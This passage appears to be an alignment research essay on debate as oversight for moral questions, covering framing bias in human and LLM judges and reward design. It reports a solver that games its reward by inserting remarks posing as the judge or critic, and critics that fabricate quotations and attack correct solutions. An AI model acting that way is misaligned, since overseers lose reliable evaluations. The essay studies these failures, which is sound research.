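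The model also needs a list of the possible states of the world. Tadepalli's *Bayesian persuasion*, which applies the model to persuasive AI, includes a doubt that anyone could write such a list in most real cases. This is even harder for a moral question, because an investigation can reveal what the patient wants but not whether the patient's wishes should settle the matter.

### How wording and order affect people

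Real judges also respond to differences in wording that should carry no information. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) showed that people can reverse their preferences when the same problem is worded differently, including when lives are at stake.

Moral expertise doesn't seem to protect people from framing effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave problems of this kind to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200. The other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Another group read the same options described by the number of deaths, so the first programme meant 600 people would die.

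| Group | Chose the gamble when the options were about saving | Chose it when they were about dying |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Others | 43% | 83% |

Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among participants who claimed expertise on framing effects.

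The order of the cases mattered too. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated diverting a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. The average was 3.2 when this case came first and 4.2 when it came after a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into the boxcar's path. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later research has confirmed such order effects in philosophers.

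It is less clear whether order also changes people's principles. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the cases substantially influenced which general principles philosophers then endorsed. In the later study, 59% of philosophers who saw the boxcar case first endorsed the principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect, compared with 62% of those who saw it second. This difference is too small to show an effect.

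David Mandel objects that the two wordings may not mean the same thing, since people could read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". In that case, it makes sense to answer differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people should then respond to each wording the same way every time, but participants who had just seen a similar problem in the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that there might be another rational explanation.

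### AI judges have their own framing effects

An AI judge's verdict may depend on how a question is worded. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model tends to answer no both when asked whether to leave the call and help, and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, had a general preference for answering "no". In their first study, the models and 285 people considered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about cooperation. The people did not share this preference. The models still showed it when Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas and when they used everyday conflicts from Reddit. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than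 people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, while the version without fine-tuning did not. So training a model to give answers that people like may have introduced them.

Other experiments found effects from even smaller changes. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models gave different moral judgments when "Case 1" and "Case 2" were relabelled "(A)" and "(B)". In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models coped fairly well with superficial changes to a story but were sensitive to whose point of view it took. Changing the required answer format, for example to a choice from fixed labels, reversed the most verdicts. In De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' experiment on argument quality,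 training slightly increased a model's tendency to accept a user's framing.

These results don't show that AI judges are easier to steer than people overall. Cheung and colleagues found models much more sensitive to wording than people, but *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) still treats the comparison as unsettled. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found a separate problem in which models acting as judges turn hedged answers into verdicts for one side. An AI judge with this problem might record a firm conclusion after a debate that left the matter open, and so directly reward the debater for certainty that nobody had reached.

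### Balanced summaries and dense facts

A debater who wants to seem neutral would probably write something like an encyclopedia entry. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text can change opinions. Shu and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read summaries of a 1919 general strike and of student protests in 1968, either taken from Wikipedia or written by GPT-4o. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave opinions on related issues, and Shu and colleagues scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

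| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, prompted towards a liberal view | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, prompted towards a conservative view | 3.36 |

The default summary shifted opinion by about half as much as the deliberately liberal one, although nobody had asked for a slant. The shift was small, and the experiment covered only two events and one model. It shows that two accurate accounts had different effects, not that Wikipedia was neutral. Summaries can also affect what people do. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, because the summaries were more positive.

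Text can also persuade by containing many facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The most effective of eight prompts told the model to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that only said to be as persuasive as possible. A prompt to appeal openly to people's moral values worked less well than the basic one. A debater may therefore be able to steer the verdict with little emotive language.

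Claims were less accurate when there were more of them. One version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation under the information prompt, and 62% of them were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The errors don't seem to have made the Claims more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

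Part of an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues resembles a clarification reward for changing the judge's mind. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and the predictor picked one. With openly available models, this made the conversations 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The chatbots weren't trained on the predictor's choices, but the result shows that selecting for changes of belief can favour less accurate replies.

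*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it had to write as slowly and briefly as a person, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

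The listeners' ratings are a bad sign for any scheme that asks the judge how much clearer things have become. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up. The effects faded from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, which is reassuring for politics but not for debate, where the debater is rewarded as soon as the debate ends.

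### Whether any framing is neutral

One could object that covert steering is impossible to avoid, because every summary has to begin somewhere and leave most things out. Even a plain-sounding phrase like "not mentioning the prognosis" may be too gentle for a doctor who listens to a patient plan a holiday they won't live to take. If all framing steers, a rule against steering would forbid all summaries, and anyone who called a summary slanted would only be preferring someone else's slant.

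Asking the judge whether a summary seemed fair wouldn't show whether it had steered the verdict. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read a text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker, either in its original form or after AI systems had repeatedly passed it on. Their average rating of how fairly it presented both sides was 6.46 out of 7 for the original and 4.46 for the passed-on version. Their average position on the speaker barely changed, though they were less confident in it. So a text can seem much less balanced without changing the verdict much, and the history summaries suggest that ordinary-looking text can change it.

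Testing the verdict works better than testing the summary. The experimenter can have the opponent write the summary, reverse the order of the considerations, or swap the labels, and check whether the verdict changes. A verdict that stays the same doesn't depend on those choices, even if none of the summaries was neutral.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gives a simple way to score such a test. Let p₊ be the probability that the judge supports a course of action when the presentation favours it, and p₋ the probability when the presentation favours the alternative. Then

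z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

Here z estimates the judge's own view, from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour), and b measures how far the presentation shifts the verdict. Huang uses these for different forms of a question, but they also work for two summaries. If judges support the doctor's silence 75% of the time after reading about "protective silence" and 30% of the time after reading about "lying", z is 0.05 and b is 0.45. These judges have almost no settled view, so their verdicts depend mostly on the wording.

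The prosecutor's test would also fail, because the conviction rate would depend entirely on who chose the investigation. It would be 60% if the prosecutor chose and zero if the defence did, since the defence would choose not to investigate.

The experimenter needs a different group of people to judge each version of the summary, because people can't forget the one they read first. Each group would need nearly 400 people for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% support. The test costs much less with an AI judge, which can start afresh each time. A large b doesn't show which debater is at fault, though. If a fair summary leaves support at 50% and a slanted one lowers it to 20%, b is 0.3, and subtracting that from both rewards would punish the fair debater too.

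### What symmetry tests miss

Swapping the summary's authors won't expose a slant they share, and copies of one model seem likely to share one. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), language models rewrote people's posts with instructions to preserve their meaning, yet one still shifted posts about feminism towards a favourable view. Using different companies' models might not solve this. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) describes research in which models from several providers shifted posts in similar directions, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty.

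The preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found could have this effect on the doctor's case. Both debaters might treat silence as the default and speaking as the step that needs justification. The verdict would then be the same whichever debater wrote the summary, and b would be zero.

The judge can also have a bias that the test can't detect. Huang asked ten leading models about 20 dilemmas, using questions such as whether they approved or opposed a course of action. In a yes-or-no question, saying "yes" always means affirming, so reversing the question can't separate the pull of the word from the pull of affirming. Huang separated them by using neutral labels such as A and B and varying what each label meant. On a scale where the largest possible pull is 1, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a pull of only −0.08 in the ordinary test, which could have been chance. The fuller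 test found a pull of +0.42 towards whichever verdict affirmed the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning looked far worse in the ordinary test, at −0.91, but nearly all of that came from the word "no" and the position of the options.

Huang also partly solved this problem by having the models state their decisions in their own words and having a separate model record which side they had taken. When models from two companies did the recording, they agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and the results matched the deciding models' graded ratings well. An AI judge in a debate could give its verdict in the same way, which would remove the effect of the answer format but not that of a summary the judge has already read.

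A judge can pass every symmetry test by ignoring what the debaters say. The judge in Carro and colleagues' debates may often have done this. A low b is therefore a good sign only if the judge also changes its verdict when it should, such as when it learns that the patient had asked for the truth.

A verdict can also fail the test for good reasons. The opponent's summary might include a relevant fact that the first one left out, or be better written. Mandel's objection also applies again, because swapping labels assumes that both describe the same thing. If the doctor had told the patient that they were recovering, "protective silence" would be false. Even when the doctor says nothing, some people think that letting a patient keep believing something false is as bad as lying, and others think the difference matters a great deal. For them, the choice between "lie" and "silence" is part of the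 moral disagreement, and a judge who responds to it may be responding to a real moral difference.

The experimenter could reduce these problems by having both debaters agree on a list of facts and then varying only the words and the order. That would stop either debater from hiding a fact the other wanted to include, but not one that both preferred to leave out. To catch such an omission, the experimenter could ask someone outside the debate, such as a nurse or a former patient's relative, to write another summary. If the verdict changed, that would show that the debaters shared an assumption, but an unchanged verdict wouldn't rule this out, because the outsider might share it too.

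## Whether an opposing debater stops the gaming

Most of the remedies so far rely on the experimenter to catch a debater that games the reward. In the original idea of debate, this is the opponent's job. If a debater tells the judge that the doctor can decide whether to lie to the dying patient by adding up harm, consent and trust, the opponent can reply that this method would let the doctor deceive someone who asked for the truth. A debater that expects this reply has less to gain from offering such a simple method.

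### What the opponent has to manage

An opponent prevents gaming only if four things are true:

1. The opponent notices the gaming.
2. The opponent earns more by exposing it than by letting it pass.
3. The opponent can expose it briefly enough for the judge to follow.
4. The judge accepts sound objections and rejects unsound ones.

The four conditions needn't hold in every debate. Suppose a false breakdown earns a debater 3 points if it survives and nothing if the opponent exposes it, while an honest explanation earns 1.5. Honesty then earns more on average if the opponent exposes more than half of false breakdowns. If each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the opponent exposes 66% of them (0.9⁴). If each holds only 80% of the time, the opponent exposes 41%, and gaming earns more.

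Several experiments in 2026 tested parts of this argument on mathematics, code and logic puzzles. None used a clarification reward or a moral question, so any conclusion about either is an inference from their results.

### Training against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team trained one model as both a solver, which answered competition-style mathematics problems, and a critic, which argued that the solver's solution was wrong. A weaker model, which didn't change during training, judged eight times whether each final answer was right. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

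The team also trained one solver without a critic and another with rewards for matching the correct answers. In the other runs, the team used the correct answers only to measure progress.

| What supplied the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. That is only two percentage points, based on three runs without a critic and four with one. The more important difference appeared later in training. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to add remarks written as if they came from the judge or the critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the solver didn't learn to do this, the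 judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability would be valuable for questions without an answer key, because nobody could measure accuracy and stop training at its peak.

The reward also overrode the instructions. When the team told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore them and solve the problems. The team told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved just like a critic told to attack. Telling debaters to clarify a moral question in good faith would probably have just as little effect if they were rewarded for something else.

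When the team trained on a fifth of the data, the results suggested that skill at convincing a judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A phrase that impresses the judge can work on any problem, while a method for solving one equation may be useless for the next. A debater that found a good way to seem clear about the dying patient might also be able to use it on every other moral question.

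### Critics that object to everything

The critic behaved worse than the solver. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, but others were quibbles, such as whether the numbers in a problem should be real or complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight verdicts, but rarely a majority. The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it.

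These results came from critics that had to be brief. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote more and more and won on almost every problem. The team's blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, says that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The team therefore penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. This kept the game balanced, but the team acknowledges that it can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

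A word limit would make some kinds of gaming harder to expose than others. An opponent needs 13 words to object, "Your sum lets the doctor deceive a patient who asked for the truth." To expose a slanted summary, the opponent may have to say what it left out, offer another description of the same facts and explain why the difference matters. Removing the limit wouldn't help against an obfuscated argument, because the opponent can't locate the error.

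A second team trained critics on easier mathematics problems at about the same time, with less encouraging results. The solver's answers improved, but the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, general terms. When it had two turns, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

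*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the difference mainly to the choice of problems. The second team's model could already solve most of its problems before training, and its judges were already good at assessing the answers. The DeepMind team thinks this led the second team to handicap the model by shortening its reasoning. If 90% of solutions are right, an honest critic that objects only to wrong ones can win at most 10% of debates, and can win more only by attacking correct solutions. In the DeepMind experiment, about a quarter of the solutions were still wrong at peak accuracy.

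Easy problems are probably only part of the explanation, since DeepMind's critic also overwhelmed the judge when it had no word limit. The second team's critic could write several times more than 150 words. Nobody has varied difficulty and length separately, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

Both teams could tolerate a dishonest critic to some extent, because they cared mainly about the solver's first answer. The DeepMind post compares the ideal critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, a user would see only the solution. Someone could use a clarification reward in the same way, to train a model whose first explanation of a moral question is good. But if the debate itself is supposed to improve the judge's understanding, the critic's turns have to help too, and a false claim that a sound explanation of the doctor's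 dilemma contains a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw" won't help the judge.

### Knowing more than the judge

An opponent can't expose what it hasn't noticed, and its objections are useful only if it can judge an argument better than the judge can. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this without training, using five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model served as both solver and critic, and the weaker one as judge. The critic could agree with the solution or dispute it. The paper compared this setup with one in which the judge saw only the solver's defense of its answer.

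The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1 score. This score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
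| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through it. These judges improved mostly by approving fewer wrong answers. In the last two pairs, the critic was only about as good as the judge, so it had little to add. The judge also checked far less once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony. Because the pairs without a better critic were also the ones where the judge checked less, the experiment can't show whether a better critic or a judge that checks would be enough by itself. Five pairs is also a small sample.

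This check would be hard to run before a moral debate, because nobody can score the critic and the judge against known right answers. One could instead test whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting particular tricks, such as a word that changes its meaning halfway through an argument. Two copies of one model should be good at recognising each other's tricks, except where they share a blind spot.

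In these pairs, letting the solver reply after a single critique made no measurable difference to how well the judge did. The DeepMind team also found no benefit from a reply with its usual judge, but it found a clear benefit with the weakened one. A reply might matter more in a moral debate, since the first debater may need to explain that the opponent has misunderstood its position. A reply would also give that debater another chance to mislead the judge.

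### Whether the critic needs a reward

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried to separate the effect of having a critic from the effect of making the critic compete. Instead of training a model, the group had it write 50 solutions to each of 28 questions from programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles, and 50 critiques of each solution. To approximate training with less compute, the group chose the solution that the judge rated highest out of several. Choosing from more solutions approximated more training.

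Without a critic, choosing solutions by the judge's approval lowered their accuracy in programming and proofs. Adding a critic countered this. Rewarding a critic for winning would encourage it to give the most damaging critique, but picking the most damaging of ten critiques worked no better overall than using an ordinary one. This suggests that asking a critic for objections may be enough, without rewarding it for winning.

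In DeepMind's preliminary runs, however, a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. Both results could be right, because a solver can learn what a fixed critic always misses over a long training run, but not when someone is only choosing among 50 solutions. Arcadia Alignment also warns that its estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a competing critic.

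If a fixed critic worked, an experimenter could add one to a moral debate in which the two debaters had no reason to object to each other. This would help most when both debaters are rewarded for making the question clearer.

### When both debaters earn by clarifying

The DeepMind and Arcadia experiments set the solver's interests against the critic's, but a clarification reward might not. Suppose both debaters earn one point each time the judge's clarity rating rises by a point, and lose nothing when it falls. If one debater lowers the rating from 5 to 3 by listing five senses of "lie" and the other raises it to 7 by dismissing the list, both earn 4 points. A direct explanation that raised the rating from 5 to 7 would have earned them only 2. Even if the experimenter counts only the overall change, the second debater gains nothing by complaining that the first one caused the confusion.

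An objection can even cost the opponent something. Suppose one debater offers a breakdown of the doctor's dilemma that raises the rating from 5 to 8, and that a false breakdown seems as clear to the judge as a sound one. The opponent can stay silent or object. If the judge accepts the objection, the rating falls to 6, and if the judge rejects it, the rating falls to 7. The judge accepts 80% of sound objections and 30% of unsound ones. The experimenter could pay the debaters in three ways:

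- **Constant-sum:** the judge divides 10 points of credit for clarifying the question. The opponent gets 3 for staying silent, 7 for an objection the judge accepts and 1 for one the judge rejects.
- **Shared:** each debater earns the overall rise in the rating.
- **Mixed:** each debater earns the average of the other two payments.

All these numbers are invented. They give the opponent the following average rewards.

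| Payment | Stays silent | Objects to a false breakdown | Objects to a sound breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-sum | 3 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Shared | 3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Mixed | 3 | 3.5 | 2.25 |

With a shared payment, the opponent does best by staying silent whether the breakdown is sound or false, so the first debater can safely offer a false one and earn the same 3 points. With a constant-sum payment, the opponent objects only when the breakdown is false. The first debater then expects 4.2 points for a false breakdown and 7 for a sound one, which gives it a good reason to be honest. Since the total is always 10, the two debaters can't both gain by colluding.

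However, this depends on the judge. Under the constant-sum payment, the opponent gains by objecting if the judge will accept the objection more than a third of the time. If the judge accepted 40% of unsound objections, the opponent would attack sound breakdowns too. The mixed payment raises the threshold to 60% for all objections, which discourages unsound ones but also stops the opponent from mentioning a real flaw that the judge would recognise only half the time. No way of splitting the payment can favour sound objections over unsound ones unless the judge can tell them apart.

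A constant-sum reward also makes clarification a contest again. Neither debater has to defend a particular side on the doctor's lie, but each can gain by making the other's explanation look confused.

### Paying for each objection separately

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes rewards that aren't constant-sum, in the hope that debaters will concede when they are wrong. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the previous one. If it does, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the other loses 2. A debater can also concede without losing any more points.

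In the post's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second AI objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The second AI concedes, having gained 1 point and lost 2.

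The penalty is larger than the gain because the debate might end at any moment. Suppose a debater has no honest reply left, but could give a dishonest one that will convince the judge for now. The debate ends immediately afterwards with probability p. If it continues, the opponent refutes the reply and the debater loses L points. The dishonest reply is therefore worth

1 − (1 − p)L.

If L is 1, this equals p, so the reply is always worth trying. If L is 2, it equals 2p − 1. This is negative when the debate is more likely to continue than to end there, and in that case the debater does better to concede.

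Vojtěch Kovařík had argued for keeping the debaters' rewards fully opposed, and the post quotes an example. A debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but not if both debaters lose when the judge is confused. A shared clarity rating also discourages debaters from raising such problems, since the most important objections to a tidy moral argument often make the question seem harder.

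After a discussion in the comments, the post's author acknowledged that the post doesn't provide much of an argument for such payments. One problem is that the first debater could lie and the opponent could concede anyway, because a dishonest reply might defeat its honest objection. The objection earns 1 point and risks 2, so it is worth making only if the reply has less than a half chance of succeeding. If every argument, honest or not, has a reply that convinces the judge, the players have no way to tell honesty from dishonesty, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy.

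The experiments offer little support for making debates less adversarial, though they hardly test this scheme. When the DeepMind team allowed draws in preliminary runs, the results were no better than without a critic. The second team's results suggest other changes, such as penalising critics for objections that the solver can show to be baseless, or having both sides give their last statements at the same time. On a moral question, simultaneous last statements are easy to arrange, but the penalty is harder to apply because somebody has to decide which objections are baseless.

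### Judging objections without an answer key

In all these experiments, researchers detected gaming by comparing verdicts with correct answers. The DeepMind team knew that its solver was fooling the judge because the solver's reward rose while its accuracy fell. In a moral debate, the experimenter would see only the rising reward, which would look like success.

In one experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used known correct answers to train the critic, but the critic still had trouble getting the judge to accept the truth. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too erratic to learn from or too reluctant to change its verdict.

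People can recognise flaws in a moral argument without agreeing on any moral theory. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of arguments about ethics and other subjects where nobody has an answer key. Experts rated each critique on several criteria, including how central its target was to the argument, how strongly it attacked that target, and whether it was correct and clear.

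One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is wrong because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better critique is that the second premise contains the hidden moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to. All three experts gave the first critique full marks for clarity but an overall score of 0 or 0.05 out of 1. The AI model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness.

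This was one of the model's largest mistakes, so it doesn't show how often AI judges go wrong, though Cooper and colleagues describe the failure as fairly typical. The mistake illustrates why a clarification reward shouldn't treat a clear objection as a good one. An experimenter could instead reward objections for being central and correct, but would need a judge who can recognise those qualities. Experts took 5 to 15 minutes to rate even short critiques, which is slow for training, and they sometimes disagreed.

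In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much experienced people agree when there are no correct answers. They asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored each proposal, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements with their partners and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. The table shows how often these preferences matched for proposals written for the same prompt. Random choices would match about half the time.

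| The researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

Overall, discussing the proposals with a partner didn't bring researchers' views closer to those of people who had talked to someone else. Discussion helped only the researchers who were very confident afterwards, and they provided just 65 of the 353 comparisons. This suggests that pointing out mistakes may not lead judges to the same view, although these researchers were talking with each other, not listening to trained debaters.

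The recorded discussions suggest which disagreements an opponent could resolve. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. An opponent could correct either in a sentence. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. A short objection is unlikely to settle those. Differences in weighting probably cause an even larger share of the disagreements about the dying patient, and misreading a smaller one.

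Baig and colleagues tested AI models on 92 pairs of proposals to which a confident researcher had given clearly different scores. They estimated that other researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. Changing the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals shared a prompt, hiding it improved the models' accuracy by 17 points.

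*TASTE* didn't give these models a critic's arguments, so it doesn't show how well they would judge a debate. A reader of the post also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal before the discussion. Because *TASTE* measures agreement with a person's preference, a model that disagrees could occasionally be right.

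Still, accuracy around this level would undermine the payments in the dying patient's case. Suppose a judge rules correctly on 77% of objections, accepting 77% of sound ones and 23% of unsound ones. Under the constant-sum payment, the opponent earns an average of 5.6 points for a sound objection, 2.4 for an unsound one and 3 for silence, so it does best to object only when the objection is sound. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, a sound objection earns 4.6 points and an unsound one 3.4, so the opponent does best to object to everything. The mixed payment would deter the unsound objections, but a sound one would earn 3 points, the same as silence.
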